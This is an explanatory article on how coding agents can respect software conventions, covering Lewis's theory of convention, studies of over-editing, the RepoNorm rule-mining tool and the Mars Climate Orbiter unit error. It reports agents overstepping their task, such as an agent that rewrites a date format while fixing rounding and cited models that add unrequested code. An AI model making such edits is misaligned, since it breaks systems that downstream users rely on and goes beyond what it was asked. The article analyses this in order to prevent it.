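# How AI coding and tool-using agents can follow software, data-format and protocol conventions

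## Why arbitrary software conventions matter

A software convention is a choice that each party follows because the others do, although another choice would have worked about as well if everyone had made it. Conventions set the unit of a number, the format of a date, the name of a field and how one program calls another. For example, a company that writes dates with the day first could have put the year first. But once its programs depend on one format, changing it in only some of them breaks the others that rely on the old one.

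Suppose a billing team's program writes a file of invoices every night, and an accounting team's program reads it every morning. Dates in the file are written day first, so 3 April 2026 is 03/04/2026. Some totals are a cent off, and a billing developer asks a coding agent (a language model that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a task) to fix the rounding. The agent does so, but it also changes the date format, as though the old one were a mistake, so the same date becomes 2026-04-03. It then runs the project's tests, which pass because they check only the totals. The next morning, the accounting program stops at the first line of the file because it expects the old date format.

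The billing program is the producer, which writes the data, and the accounting program is the consumer, which reads it. The file is their interface, the boundary where two programs exchange data or calls. Everything on the consumers' side is downstream, including programs the billing team doesn't know about. Many interfaces are APIs (application programming interfaces), which are the calls, names and data shapes that a program offers to others. Some interfaces have a schema, a machine-readable description of the data's fields and their types, but a schema that gave the date's type only as "text" would have allowed both date formats. The agent's edit is a breaking change, which is a change that causes an existing consumer to fail or give wrong results.

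Tool-using agents, which are language models that act by sending structured calls to outside programs, depend on conventions in the same way. When an agent books a meeting room through a calendar's API, it writes the date and the calendar program reads it.

Unrequested edits like the one to the dates are common in small repairs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest fix for each. For a bug that needed a change to only one line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions and resampling. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. When the leading models were asked to keep as much of the original code as possible, their average amount of editing beyond the smallest fix fell by about a third, and slightly more of their repairs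 worked.

Over-editing is milder in whole repositories. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) reverted each block of changes in turn in 7,660 successful patches by 18 models and reran the tests. On a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were not needed to pass the tests. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising or swallowing an error on nearby inputs. Human developers left slightly more unneeded code than the agents by the same test. They did 4.5 percentage points better on a second measure, as expected, since it uses the developer's own patch as its reference.

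Agents do not break interfaces more often than people overall. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) searched Python pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting) for potential breaking changes. They found them in 3.45% of the agents' file-level patches and 7.40% of the humans'. But agents had higher rates than humans in maintenance work, at 6.72% against 4.36% in refactoring (restructuring code with the aim of leaving its behaviour unchanged) and 9.35% against 4.95% in routine chores. The detector checks for structural changes, such as a renamed function or an altered parameter, so it would have missed the billing agent's edit, which changed the date format inside a text field.

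### Lewis's account of convention

The standard analysis of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). It starts from coordination problems, in which two or more people must each choose an action, their interests mostly coincide, and their choices can fit together in at least two ways. Lewis gives an example from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, or both waited, they did not reconnect. Residents settled on a rule that the original caller rings back. The opposite rule would also have worked, with slightly more trouble, because one person would still have rung while the other waited.

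Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, concerns a regularity R in what the members of a population do in a situation that keeps recurring. R is a convention if these conditions hold every time, and it is common knowledge in the population that they do:

- everyone conforms to R, and expects the rest to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
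- everyone wants all to conform to R, provided that all but one at least are doing so;
- there is another possible regularity, incompatible with R, that everyone would want all to follow on the same proviso.

Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions. In the invoice case, the recurrent situation is the nightly handover, R is the day-first date, and the alternative is the year-first date. The last condition makes a convention arbitrary. It requires each alternative to be good enough that everyone would do their part if the others did, but the alternatives need not be equally good.

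Philosophers have challenged nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and two of the challenges bear on software. Tyler Burge denied that participants must know of an alternative. On his view, a developer who has never imagined another way to write a date is still following a convention, which seems right. Margaret Gilbert objected that a convention doesn't require near-complete conformity, because a group can have a convention of sending thank-you notes even if few members still send them. Similarly, Lewis's definition excludes a style guide that most of a project's files ignore, but Gilbert's objection suggests that it might still count.

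People reach a convention by agreement, by precedent or, when they have neither, by choosing an option that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) called such an option a focal point. In his informal experiments, people often settled on the status quo because it was more obvious than change.

### When the better format is the worse choice

We can model the invoice case as a game with made-up numbers. If both teams keep the old date format, each gets a payoff of 1. If both move to the better one, each gets 1.2. If they use different formats, the import fails and each gets 0. Each cell below gives billing's payoff, followed by accounting's.

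| | Accounting keeps the old format | Accounting switches |
|---|---|---|
| Billing keeps the old format | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Billing switches | 0, 0 | 1.2, 1.2 |

Both matching outcomes are stable, since neither team gains by departing from one on its own. If accounting switches with probability p, billing can expect 1.2p by switching and 1 − p by staying. Switching is therefore better for billing only when 1.2p > 1 − p, or when p is greater than 1/2.2, about 45%.

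An agent can be right that a format is better and still do harm by adopting it. In the opening case, nobody had told the accounting team about the new format, so p was close to zero. If p is 5%, switching is worth 0.06 and staying is worth 0.95. Even if the new format were ten times as good as the old one, switching would be the better choice for billing only if p were above 1/11, or about 9%.

What would change the answer is a higher p. Lewis regarded explicit agreement as an especially effective way to produce the expectations that coordination needs, and a message to the accounting team before the change would do more for the billing team than any further argument about date formats. (With many consumers, each of them has to move, and the cost grows.)

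### Three kinds of rule

Some rules exist only so that everyone does the same thing. A project can indent its code with tabs or with spaces, and either will do. A file that mixes them looks different in different editors, and Python won't run a block that mixes them inconsistently. Many projects enforce their choice with a checker, a program that tests whether work follows one stated rule. The checker gives everyone an extra reason to comply, but the choice is still arbitrary. Lewis makes the same point about driving. The highway patrol punishes Americans who drive on the left, yet he would drive on the left himself if he expected everyone else to.

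Programs that exchange dates need to agree on a format, but some formats are also better than others. Year-first dates sort correctly as plain text because the largest unit comes first, whereas a text sort of day-first dates puts 03/04/2026 before the earlier date 21/11/2025. As in the game above, a team benefits from switching to the better format only if the programs that read its dates can handle it.

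Other rules have a purpose of their own. Suppose a login form puts whatever the user types into a database query. A malicious user can type a quotation mark followed by query commands, and the database will run them. Escaping the input, which means marking such characters so that the database treats them as ordinary text, prevents this (as does sending the input separately from the query). The protection works whether or not anyone else's program does the same. In game theory, this is a dominant choice, one that a player prefers whatever the others do, so it requires no coordination. Such a rule can still need a convention alongside it. If two layers of a program both escape the same name, O'Brien may end up in the database as O''Brien, so the layers' authors need a shared understanding of which layer escapes it.

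The boundaries between these kinds of rule are not sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and later Cailin O'Connor, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, and that O'Connor expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional. For an agent at work, the useful question is how much of the reason for following a rule would disappear if other people stopped following it. Nearly all of the reason for choosing tabs or spaces would disappear, while the reason for escaping input would be unaffected.

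An agent that asks only whether a rule is sensible will therefore handle the escaping rule well and the indentation rule badly. Four spaces are no better than a tab in themselves, so the agent concludes that it is free to ignore the rule. It misses the reason for the rule, which is the hundreds of other files and the people who work on them. Asking the same question about dates does harm, because year-first is clearly the better format but using it breaks the import. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in their small repairs, where models often treated the existing code as suspect even though the bug was tiny. They suggest that telling a model to preserve the code leads it to treat the code as evidence instead.

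### Two errors, loud and silent

An agent can go wrong by breaking a convention that others rely on, as in the invoice case, or by copying a local habit that nobody relies on. For example, every function in an old module might catch and discard all errors because its first author was in a hurry, even though no other code depends on this. An agent that follows the same pattern when it adds a function will hide that function's errors too.

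On Lewis's account, that habit of discarding errors is a regularity but not a convention, since nobody prefers to follow it on the ground that others do. Ruth Millikan instead counts any pattern that people reproduce because of precedent, which might well include this one. Calling a habit a convention therefore doesn't settle whether an agent should copy it. It is more useful to ask who would be worse off if this one function were different.

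*Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note, argues that a single person can have conventions, because past and future selves have to coordinate. One of its examples is a woman who tips over her medicine bottle at night so that in the morning she will know she has taken her pill. A script that only its author uses can work the same way. If she always puts the raw data in one folder, she will look for it there next month. An agent that moves the folder while tidying up breaks her convention, even though no one else is involved.

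Some failures are also harder to notice than others. The accounting import stopped with an error, and someone could trace the cause that morning. If the agent had instead put the month first and written 3 April as 04/03/2026, the import, built for day-first dates, would have read 4 March and carried on. A wrong result that raises no error is a silent failure, and this one might go unnoticed until a customer complained about a reminder for a bill that was not yet due. Silent failures can be far more expensive, as when NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after two programs treated the same numbers as being in different units.

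The game above gave every mismatch a payoff of 0, which suits an obvious failure that someone repairs quickly. Lewis notes that the confidence a person needs before acting depends on all the payoffs, including the loss from guessing wrong. Suppose the old import would silently misread the new format, so billing loses 10 if it switches alone, and the other payoffs stay the same. Switching is now worth 1.2p − 10(1 − p), which is better than staying only when p is above 11/12.2. Billing would have to be about 90% sure that accounting was switching too, up from about 45%.

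## Finding the conventions that govern a change

The billing developer asked only about rounding, so nothing in the request told the agent that dates had to be day first or that another team's program read them. An agent can often find such facts by searching the repository (the stored files and change history of a software project) before it edits anything. A sensible order is:

1. Read the written rules. These are in the contribution guide, any instruction file for coding agents, the settings of formatters and other checkers, and the build workflows, which are scripts that a server runs on each proposed change.
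2. Look for unwritten rules in the way existing code does the same job.
3. Work out which files each rule covers.
4. Look for exceptions.
5. Find out who consumes the output of the code that is about to change.

Written rules come first because they are quick to read and a maintainer has already settled them. In the invoice case, they might not have covered dates. But the second step could have shown that the team's other exports also put the day first. The fifth could have shown that the program saves its file to a shared folder every night and that nothing in the repository opens it, so something elsewhere probably does.

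### Written rules

An agent can't infer a project's rules from what it knows of other projects. Django and Flask are both Python web frameworks, but Django's maintainers require an issue number in commit messages (the notes attached to saved changes) and Flask's forbid one. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, collected 823 rules from 12 Python projects and found that only 12 of the rules resembled one in another project. They also found that agents rarely look up the rules. Even when the prompt gave the address of the documents containing them, agents tried to fetch a document in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved any of the text in 12.6%.

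*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that missed a written rule while working on Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates such as web pages. Jinja templates apply functions called filters to values, and the agent, running Qwen 3.5 Flash, was asked to add a case-sensitivity option to the filter that groups items. It changed the code, added tests and updated the built-in documentation, and its patch passed all 171 functional checks. But Jinja's contribution guide also requires an entry in the changelog, the file that lists what changed in each release, and the agent didn't write one. The task description hadn't mentioned the changelog, and the functional checks couldn't reveal the omission because the new option works with or without an entry.

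Contribution guides have gaps and errors. Zheng, Zhou and Tan (2026), in *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short*, cite an earlier analysis that sorted guidance into six categories, from choosing a task to submitting the change, and found that 52% of projects lacked at least three. They add that the file paths, issue labels and scripts in a guide can become invalid as the project changes. Projects can also depart from their own guidelines. Elazhary, Storey and colleagues (2019), in *Do as I Do, Not as I Say*, compared the guidelines of 53 GitHub projects with their recorded activity and found that about 68% of the projects diverged significantly from the prescribed process.

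An agent should therefore check a written rule against the repository by confirming that any folder it names exists and any command it gives runs. Zheng and colleagues automated part of this check. Of the passages their program flagged as conflicting with the repository's current state, 97.3% did conflict, and they estimate it caught 91.5% of all such conflicts. Settings and build workflows are less likely to be out of date, because a server acts on them whenever someone proposes a change. An agent can still misjudge from them how widely a rule applies, and He and colleagues caution that one command in one workflow doesn't establish a rule for the whole repository.

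Some reasons are recorded only in old code reviews. The motivating example in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) is a Django issue that stayed open for nearly ten years. When a developer proposed a fix, reviewers compared three possible solutions, and their discussion contained design constraints that the issue report didn't mention. If people have argued over a piece of code, its review threads are worth searching too.

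### Unwritten rules

Researchers were extracting unwritten conventions from code well before coding agents existed. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) divided coding conventions into laws, which a team states and enforces, and mores, which emerge from common practice. The paper found that 38% of 169 sampled code reviews at Microsoft contained feedback about conventions, so developers were often breaking conventions in work they considered finished.

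Their tool, Naturalize, learns a project's habits of naming and formatting. It uses an n-gram model, which estimates how probable each word or symbol in the code is, given the few that come before it. To assess a variable's name, the tool collects other names that the project uses in similar surroundings, tries each one in the code and scores the result:

s(y) = (1/N) log P(y)

Here y is the piece of code, N is the number of words and symbols in it, and P(y) is the probability the model assigns to it. A higher score means the code looks more like the rest of the project. Naturalize suggests a new name only if its score beats the existing name's by a set margin, so it makes no suggestion where the project shows no consensus. In one codebase, for example, some empty methods had a space between their braces and others didn't. When the researchers required a suggestion at half of the possible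 places, the tool recovered the original name 94% of the time.

The researchers submitted 18 of Naturalize's renamings to open-source projects, which accepted 14. One rejection came from JUnit, a Java testing library. Naturalize had proposed changing the name "e" to "t" because similar code elsewhere in the project used "t", but the developers replied that their convention was "e". When the researchers showed them the code behind the suggestion, the developers changed the names there instead. Naturalize had described the code correctly, but that code broke the project's convention. An agent that finds code that contradicts a written rule should usually follow the rule in new code and report the mismatch.

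A rule can matter even when the code contains only one instance of it. He and colleagues give an example from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, the units that language models process. Its encoder rejects text containing surrogates, codes from a different text encoding that make a Python string malformed. The existing function catches the resulting error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add an option for encoding text in overlapping chunks. It kept the repair in the old path, as the task explicitly required, but its new path called the encoder directly, without the repair. The patch still passed all 18 functional checks. The agent could have avoided the mistake by checking what problem the old code handled and whether the same problem could occur in the new code.

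### How RepoNorm searches a repository

He and colleagues built a program called RepoNorm that does much of this search before any task begins and saves the results for agents to consult. They use the word "norm" for requirements, recommendations and well-supported habits in the code, so it covers more than conventions. They write each norm as

n = (r, s, c, e)

where r is the rule, s is its scope (the files it governs), c is the condition under which it applies, and e is any exception. Take the instruction "For new tests, use pytest", which names a Python testing tool. The rule is to use pytest, the scope is the tests folder, the condition is that someone is adding a test, and there is no exception. Without the condition, an agent might rewrite every old test.

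Some written rules specify exactly which files they cover. With EditorConfig, a file format for settings such as indentation, an editor looks for settings in the source file's folder and every folder above it, stopping once it reaches a settings file marked as the root. Each section of settings applies only to files whose names match its pattern, and a later match overrides an earlier one. An agent that reads only the top-level settings could therefore indent a file in a subfolder wrongly.

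RepoNorm has to work out the scope of rules written in ordinary prose. It gathers guides, configuration and workflows, splits them into short units, and has a language model draft norms with references to the supporting text. It then confirms that this text exists, and a separate model call checks whether the text justifies the rule, its scope and its condition. For example, a draft norm requiring pytest for all existing tests would fail this last check if the instruction it quoted, even correctly, had a narrower scope.

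To find unwritten norms, RepoNorm first indexes the functions in the code and the calls between them, and a model describes what small units of code do. In Jinja, for example, the filters `first` and `random` both return a configured "undefined" value, which stands for a missing result, when their input is empty. This suggests a general rule that filters that reduce a sequence to a single value return an undefined value on empty input.

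RepoNorm then looks for counterexamples. It lists every function in Jinja's filter file and classifies each one it inspects as support, a counterexample, ineligible or unknown. If there are too many to inspect, it takes a sample and records how many it left out. `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` support the rule, but `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore narrows the rule to filters that select one element from their input, which `sum` and `join` don't do.

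The narrower rule would matter to an agent adding a filter that multiplies numbers. The broad rule would make the filter return an undefined value for an empty list. With the narrower rule, the agent could follow `sum` instead and would probably return 1, because multiplying by 1, like adding 0, changes nothing.

If a question remains, RepoNorm searches the project's Git history, which records each saved version. For the Jinja rule, it can check whether developers kept the behaviour when they moved the asynchronous versions of the filters next to the ordinary ones. The recorded change shows that they did. Whatever the history shows, RepoNorm accepts a norm only if current evidence supports it and no important conflict remains. It rejects a norm if current code contradicts the central claim, and sets uncertain cases aside for review. It files accepted norms by the part of the repository they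 govern and labels each one as required, recommended or merely observed.

### How much RepoNorm helped

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 coding tasks from six fairly small Python repositories, which they call RepoNormBench. They wrote 160 reference norms without looking at RepoNorm's output, and wrote automated checks for whether patches followed those norms. Three models attempted every task with no added guidance, with general documentation from a tool called CodeWiki, and with RepoNorm's norms. Each cell in the table gives the result without added guidance, then the result with RepoNorm. Compliance is the share of applicable norms that a patch followed, averaged over tasks.

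| Model | Overall compliance | Contribution rules | Passed functional tests | Passed tests and followed every norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% → 72.6% | 33.8% → 49.2% | 59.5% → 68.6% | 3.3% → 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63.9% → 68.7% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 2.5% → 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6% → 63.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% | 30.6% → 36.4% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

In relative terms, overall compliance rose by 7.4 to 10.8%, and compliance with contribution rules, such as those on tests, documentation, changelogs and style, rose by 31.6 to 45.4%. Compliance with rules about the program's behaviour was already between 88 and 96% and barely changed. CodeWiki's documentation didn't consistently improve compliance, which suggests that agents benefit more from a list of obligations than from a general description of the code. The gains in functional success weren't statistically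 significant.

RepoNorm's norms are fairly accurate but far from complete. In a sample of 300 entries, GPT-6 Astra judged 86% to be correct in every field. Two human reviewers rechecked 140 entries, some from this sample and the rest from a sample of a looser version of RepoNorm that accepted more of the uncertain cases. The reviewers agreed on 126 entries, and their shared verdict matched the model's on 114 of those. But RepoNorm fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference norms. The looser version covered 84, but its sampled accuracy was lower, at 75%. An agent shouldn't assume that RepoNorm lists every rule.

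Preparing the norms took about nine minutes per repository version, and the agents then used about a third more tokens on their tasks. He and colleagues didn't test the parts of RepoNorm separately, so we can't tell from their results whether the search for counterexamples or the use of Git history produced the gains. All three models were lightweight, and a stronger model might find more of the rules unaided.

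### Telling a convention from an accident

Suppose the billing agent finds ten exports in its repository, all with the day first in their dates. If each developer had chosen between two formats by tossing a coin, the probability that the other nine exports would match the first would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. A shared convention is a much better explanation. But if developers made the other nine by copying the first, the match is almost no evidence of a convention, because all ten formats come from one decision.

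RepoNorm makes allowance for this. Jinja's `min` and `max` filters share a helper function, so their matching behaviour doesn't count as support from two separate implementations. An agent can make a similar check by looking for shared helpers and near-identical blocks, and by using the change history to see whether one file began as a copy of another. (Other programs may still rely on a pattern that spread by copying, so its origin doesn't make it safe to change.)

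Counterexamples matter as much as the number of instances. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues used both to find hundreds of errors in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems without knowing the systems' rules in advance. Their program looked for patterns such as one call that locks a resource and another that unlocks it. If the two calls occur together in 999 cases out of 1,000, the pairing is probably a rule and the one deviation is probably an error. A pairing that occurs only once is probably a coincidence. Finding some errors required no counting. For example, one piece of Linux code checked whether a pointer (a stored memory address) was empty, then tried to use it when it was.

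An agent still has to read the counterexamples, because they can have different causes. A single deviation among a thousand may be a bug, while `sum` and `join` differ from the other Jinja filters for good reason. A cluster of recent deviations might be the start of a new convention. If the three newest billing exports put the year first, the team may be partway through changing the format, and the agent should look for a record of the decision or ask about it.

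How often a pattern occurs doesn't show whether anyone relies on it. For example, every function in an old module might discard errors even though nobody relies on that, while an accounting import might fail if someone changes the one line that sets the invoice date. Before changing a file format, an agent has to find out who reads the file.

### Consumers that no search will find

An agent can look for consumers by searching for the name of the function, field or file it intends to change, including in tests, documentation and deployment settings. It should then check for consumers outside the repository. If the project publishes a package, uploads a file or writes to a shared database, someone outside probably depends on the result. Within one organisation, the agent may be able to search other teams' repositories or read logs that record who opened the file.

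A consumer in another company may leave no trace in any of these places. A customer's accountant could have written a script that reads the invoices, and the billing team might not know about it. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that silently use another system's output, and describes them as a danger where producers don't control access. According to Hyrum's law, a rule of thumb among software engineers, if an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have someone depending on it. Some evidence is outside software, such as an agreement that two managers made by phone. Even good access logs can be misleading, because a program that runs only at the end of the financial year won't appear in last month's records.

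How much an empty search proves depends on where the output goes. If only one file can call a private helper function, finding no other callers nearly proves that none exist, but finding no readers for a nightly file in a shared folder proves very little. The billing agent should have fixed the rounding, left the dates alone and said in its pull request that it couldn't identify who reads the file.

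## Passing measurements in the right units

A program can read the right field in the right file and still get the wrong value, because a bare number doesn't show its unit. A written rule about units doesn't prevent this if the program that wrote the number didn't follow it, which is how NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The orbiter left Earth in December 1998 to study the weather on Mars. During the flight, sunlight pushing on its lopsided solar array kept speeding up the flywheels that controlled its orientation. The spacecraft fired small thrusters to slow them down, and each firing also slightly changed its path. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a ground program called SM_FORCES calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file. Engineers at the contractor,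 Lockheed Martin Astronautics, supplied these figures to navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who used them to work out where the orbiter was heading.

The interface specification clearly required the impulse in newton-seconds (N·s), but the developers of SM_FORCES didn't follow it, and the program wrote the impulse in pound-force seconds (lbf·s). Unlike the billing agent's year-first dates, this wasn't an attempted improvement.

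One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a hypothetical firing of 10 lbf·s delivers 44.5 N·s. If the file contains the number 10, a navigation program that expects newton-seconds reads it as 10 N·s and omits the other 34.5 N·s. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kg at launch, so the missing impulse causes a velocity error of 34.5/629, or about 5.5 centimetres a second. Uncorrected, that error would put the orbiter nearly 5 km further from its predicted position every day. The real firings also happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected.

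On 8 September 1999, the navigators planned a last course correction that would take the orbiter past Mars at a height of 226 km. Their estimates then fell as it approached:

| Time of estimate | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Planning the last correction | 226 km |
| The week after the correction on 15 September | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before the engine burn on 23 September | As low as 110 km |
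| After the loss, using the right units | 57 km |

The engineers thought the orbiter could survive a pass at 80 km or higher. It went behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and nobody heard from it again.

### Why nobody caught the error

The navigators had signs of trouble for months. Format errors made the thruster files unusable for the first four months of the flight, so the navigators relied on e-mails from the contractor to learn when the thrusters fired. They started using corrected files in April, and within about a week they could see that the files understated the effect of the firings. But they could measure the orbiter's speed only along the line from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line.

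The orbiter's own software calculated the same velocity changes in the right units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. The board thought an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the error. When the navigators did find conflicts in their data, they discussed them by e-mail instead of filing formal reports. Shortly before arrival, the team talked about an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbiter's path but hadn't prepared one. They found the unit error on 29 September, six days after the loss.

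The board named the wrong unit as the root cause and listed eight contributing causes. These were:

- the undetected error in modelling the spacecraft's velocity
- the navigators' unfamiliarity with the spacecraft
- the emergency manoeuvre that nobody carried out
- a poor handover from development to operations
- poor communication
- too few navigators
- inadequate training
- inadequate testing of the ground software

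NASA's investigators wrote that people make mistakes on spacecraft projects, but that a project's processes usually catch them before they become critical. On this view, using the wrong unit was an ordinary mistake, and failing to catch it was more serious. The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the thruster software from end to end. A simple test could have fed in a firing of known size and checked that the output was 44.5 rather than 10.

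### What unit checks can guarantee

Dimensional analysis checks that a calculation combines compatible kinds of quantity. It would reject adding an impulse to a distance, for example. But a check on dimensions alone can't distinguish newton-seconds from pound-force seconds, because both measure impulse and have the dimensions of mass times length divided by time.

Unit-aware types are stricter because they make the unit part of a value's type. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) defines a small programming language that works this way and proves what its checks guarantee. A program can't add metres to feet, even though both are lengths, unless the programmer explicitly converts one to the other. The language allows conversions only between units of the same dimension. If SM_FORCES had been written in such a language, adding an impulse in pound-force seconds to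 one in newton-seconds would have caused an error before the program ran.

The language also checks the conversion factors. Suppose a programmer declares that a yard is 3 feet, that a foot is 0.3048 metres and, by mistake, that a yard is 0.9 metres. The first two declarations make a yard 3 × 0.3048 = 0.9144 metres, which contradicts the third, so the checker rejects the set. It also rejects a set that lacks a factor a conversion might need. But it can't detect a wrong factor that no other declaration contradicts, so it would accept 0.3084 metres to the foot if that were the only declaration.

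Allen proves that a program can drop the unit labels from its values while it runs and still produce the same numbers. The checks therefore add little work at run time, but a correctly typed program can write a bare 10 to a file. If the producer's code labels that value as pound-force seconds and the consumer's code labels it as newton-seconds, both programs pass their own checks, even though the consumer's label is only an assumption about what the producer wrote. *Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) proposes a compiler that would carry such guarantees between processes and across networks by having both ends share a contract for interpreting the data.

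Unit errors remain common inside programs too. Allen cites a 2017 survey in which a detector by Ore and colleagues found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems. Another checker found that a weather model converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, making the result a trillion times too small.

### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy below addresses a different part of the problem. The middle column shows how each would handle a firing of 10 lbf·s.

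| Remedy | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in the field name | `impulse_lbf_s: 10` | The producer puts a value in another unit under that name |
| Unit field beside the value | `impulse: 10, unit: "lbf·s"` | The consumer ignores the unit field |
| Standard unit code | `impulse: 10, unit: "[lbf_av].s"` | The consumer ignores the code or doesn't support it |
| Unit-aware types | The producer's code gives the value the type lbf·s | The file contains only the number |
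| One conversion at a fixed boundary | The producer holds 10 and writes 44.5 N·s | Other code converts again, or no code converts |
| Plausibility range | The consumer rejects values that are too small or too large | A wrong value falls inside the range |

Putting the unit in the field name takes little effort, and people and agents see it on every line that uses the field. If the producer changes the unit, it should also change the name. Consumers that look for the old name will then usually stop with an error, which is better than silently treating the new values as if they were in the old unit. A separate unit field suits data whose unit varies between records, but it protects only consumers that read it.

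Standard codes help when a unit's everyday name is ambiguous. Until the end of 2022, the United States had two official feet, one of them only for surveying, which differed by two parts in a million. The difference is negligible when measuring a table, but it shifts a point 2,000,000 feet from a map's origin by 4 feet. The Unified Code for Units of Measure, a widely used standard, gives the two feet different codes. Capital letters also matter because "mg" means milligrams and "Mg" means megagrams, which are a billion times as large.

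Plausibility ranges reliably catch only large errors. A range is certain to catch an error of a factor of k only if the largest legitimate value is less than k times the smallest. If real firings vary from 5 to 100 N·s, the largest is 20 times the smallest. The range would therefore catch every error of a factor of 1,000, which is the size of the error when a program reads a millisecond timestamp as seconds. But it would accept the 10 that should have been 44.5.

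A second measurement of the same quantity is a better check. If the file gives 10 and the spacecraft's figure is 44.5, the ratio of 4.45 strongly suggests that the first is in pounds of force and the second in newtons. An agent can compare such ratios with common conversion factors, like 2.2 for kilograms to pounds or 3.28 for metres to feet.

### Converting once

Conversions cause errors when either of two parts of a system could be responsible for them. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a system that reads physics papers and proposes additions to a public collection of experimental limits on dark matter. Each limit is a curve showing how strongly a dark-matter particle of a given mass could still interact with ordinary matter. Some papers plot this strength as a coupling g, others as g², and others as a lifetime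 or a decay rate. The rule for converting between them is often only in the repository's plotting code.

One version of the system is a fixed pipeline in which a language model reads the curve and a registry of reviewed rules converts the values. At first, the model could convert values too. One paper plotted the square of a coupling, and the pipeline sometimes took the square root twice, once in the model and once in the registry, and sometimes not at all. If the plotted value is 10⁻¹⁶, the coupling is 10⁻⁸. Skipping the square root leaves 10⁻¹⁶, which is eight orders of magnitude too small, and taking it twice gives 10⁻⁴. Yuan and Ramanathan report that these mistakes caused errors of about eight orders of magnitude, even though the model had read the curve correctly.

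They fixed this by requiring the model to return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity on the axis, leaving the registry to convert them once. The typical error for that paper then fell to about 10%. The same approach works for units in general. An agent can pass on the original number with its unit and leave the conversion to one piece of code.

The model could still convert a value by mistake and label it as unconverted, so the registry also checks whether the size of the numbers fits the label. A squared coupling should be far smaller than an unsquared one, so if the values already look unsquared, the pipeline doesn't take the square root again. In one case, this avoided an error of six orders of magnitude. The evidence is thin, since the square-root example comes from one paper and only three papers triggered the size check. All these figures come from runs with Claude Opus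 4.8.

Yuan and Ramanathan found that the pipeline, even with the registry, did worse overall than an agent that chose its own way to read each paper and did its own conversions. They counted a curve as a success if it covered nearly the same range of masses as the repository's version and at least 90% of its values were within a factor of two of that version's. With Claude Fable 5, the agent succeeded on 52.6% of 272 curves and the pipeline on 20.9% of 249. For one paper, the pipeline gave the right conversion equation but didn't apply it, while the agent did.

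This comparison suggests that a capable agent can do the conversion, as long as no later code repeats it. A weaker model may be a poor choice, since the agent succeeded on only 8.6% of curves with Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison doesn't test the single-conversion rule, because the two workflows differed in many other ways.

### Tests that a wrong factor can pass

The common test of converting a value and then converting it back can't reveal a wrong conversion factor. If a program multiplies metres by the wrong number to get feet, then divides by the same number to get metres again, it returns the original value. Allen's analysis certifies that no error in the declared factors can change the result of such a round trip. Yuan and Ramanathan's benchmark has a similar limitation because it converts the extracted curve and the reference curve with the same registry. A wrong factor that multiplies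 both curves leaves the difference between them unchanged, so Yuan and Ramanathan had to check the factors separately against the repository's code and the physics literature.

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no experience in the field used language models to build a simulation of graphene growing in a heated tube. In a run with GPT-5.4, the gas entered the tube at 14.6 metres a second instead of 3.45. The simulation still passed the test for that stage, which required the gas in the middle of the tube to move at twice its entry speed, because that ratio is the same at any entry speed. The error went unnoticed for thirteen prompts, through several later stages of the work. Chiang and He don't trace 14.6 to a unit error, but a unit error in the entry speed would have passed the same test.

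A short calculation would have revealed the error. The gas flowed at 100.5 cubic centimetres a minute, measured at 0 °C and normal atmospheric pressure. It entered the tube at 300 kelvin (27 °C) and about 1/950 of atmospheric pressure, so it expanded to about 1,043 times that volume, or roughly 1,750 cubic centimetres a second. The tube was 2.54 cm wide, which gives a cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres. Dividing the flow by the cross-section gives about 345 centimetres a second, or 3.45 metres a second.

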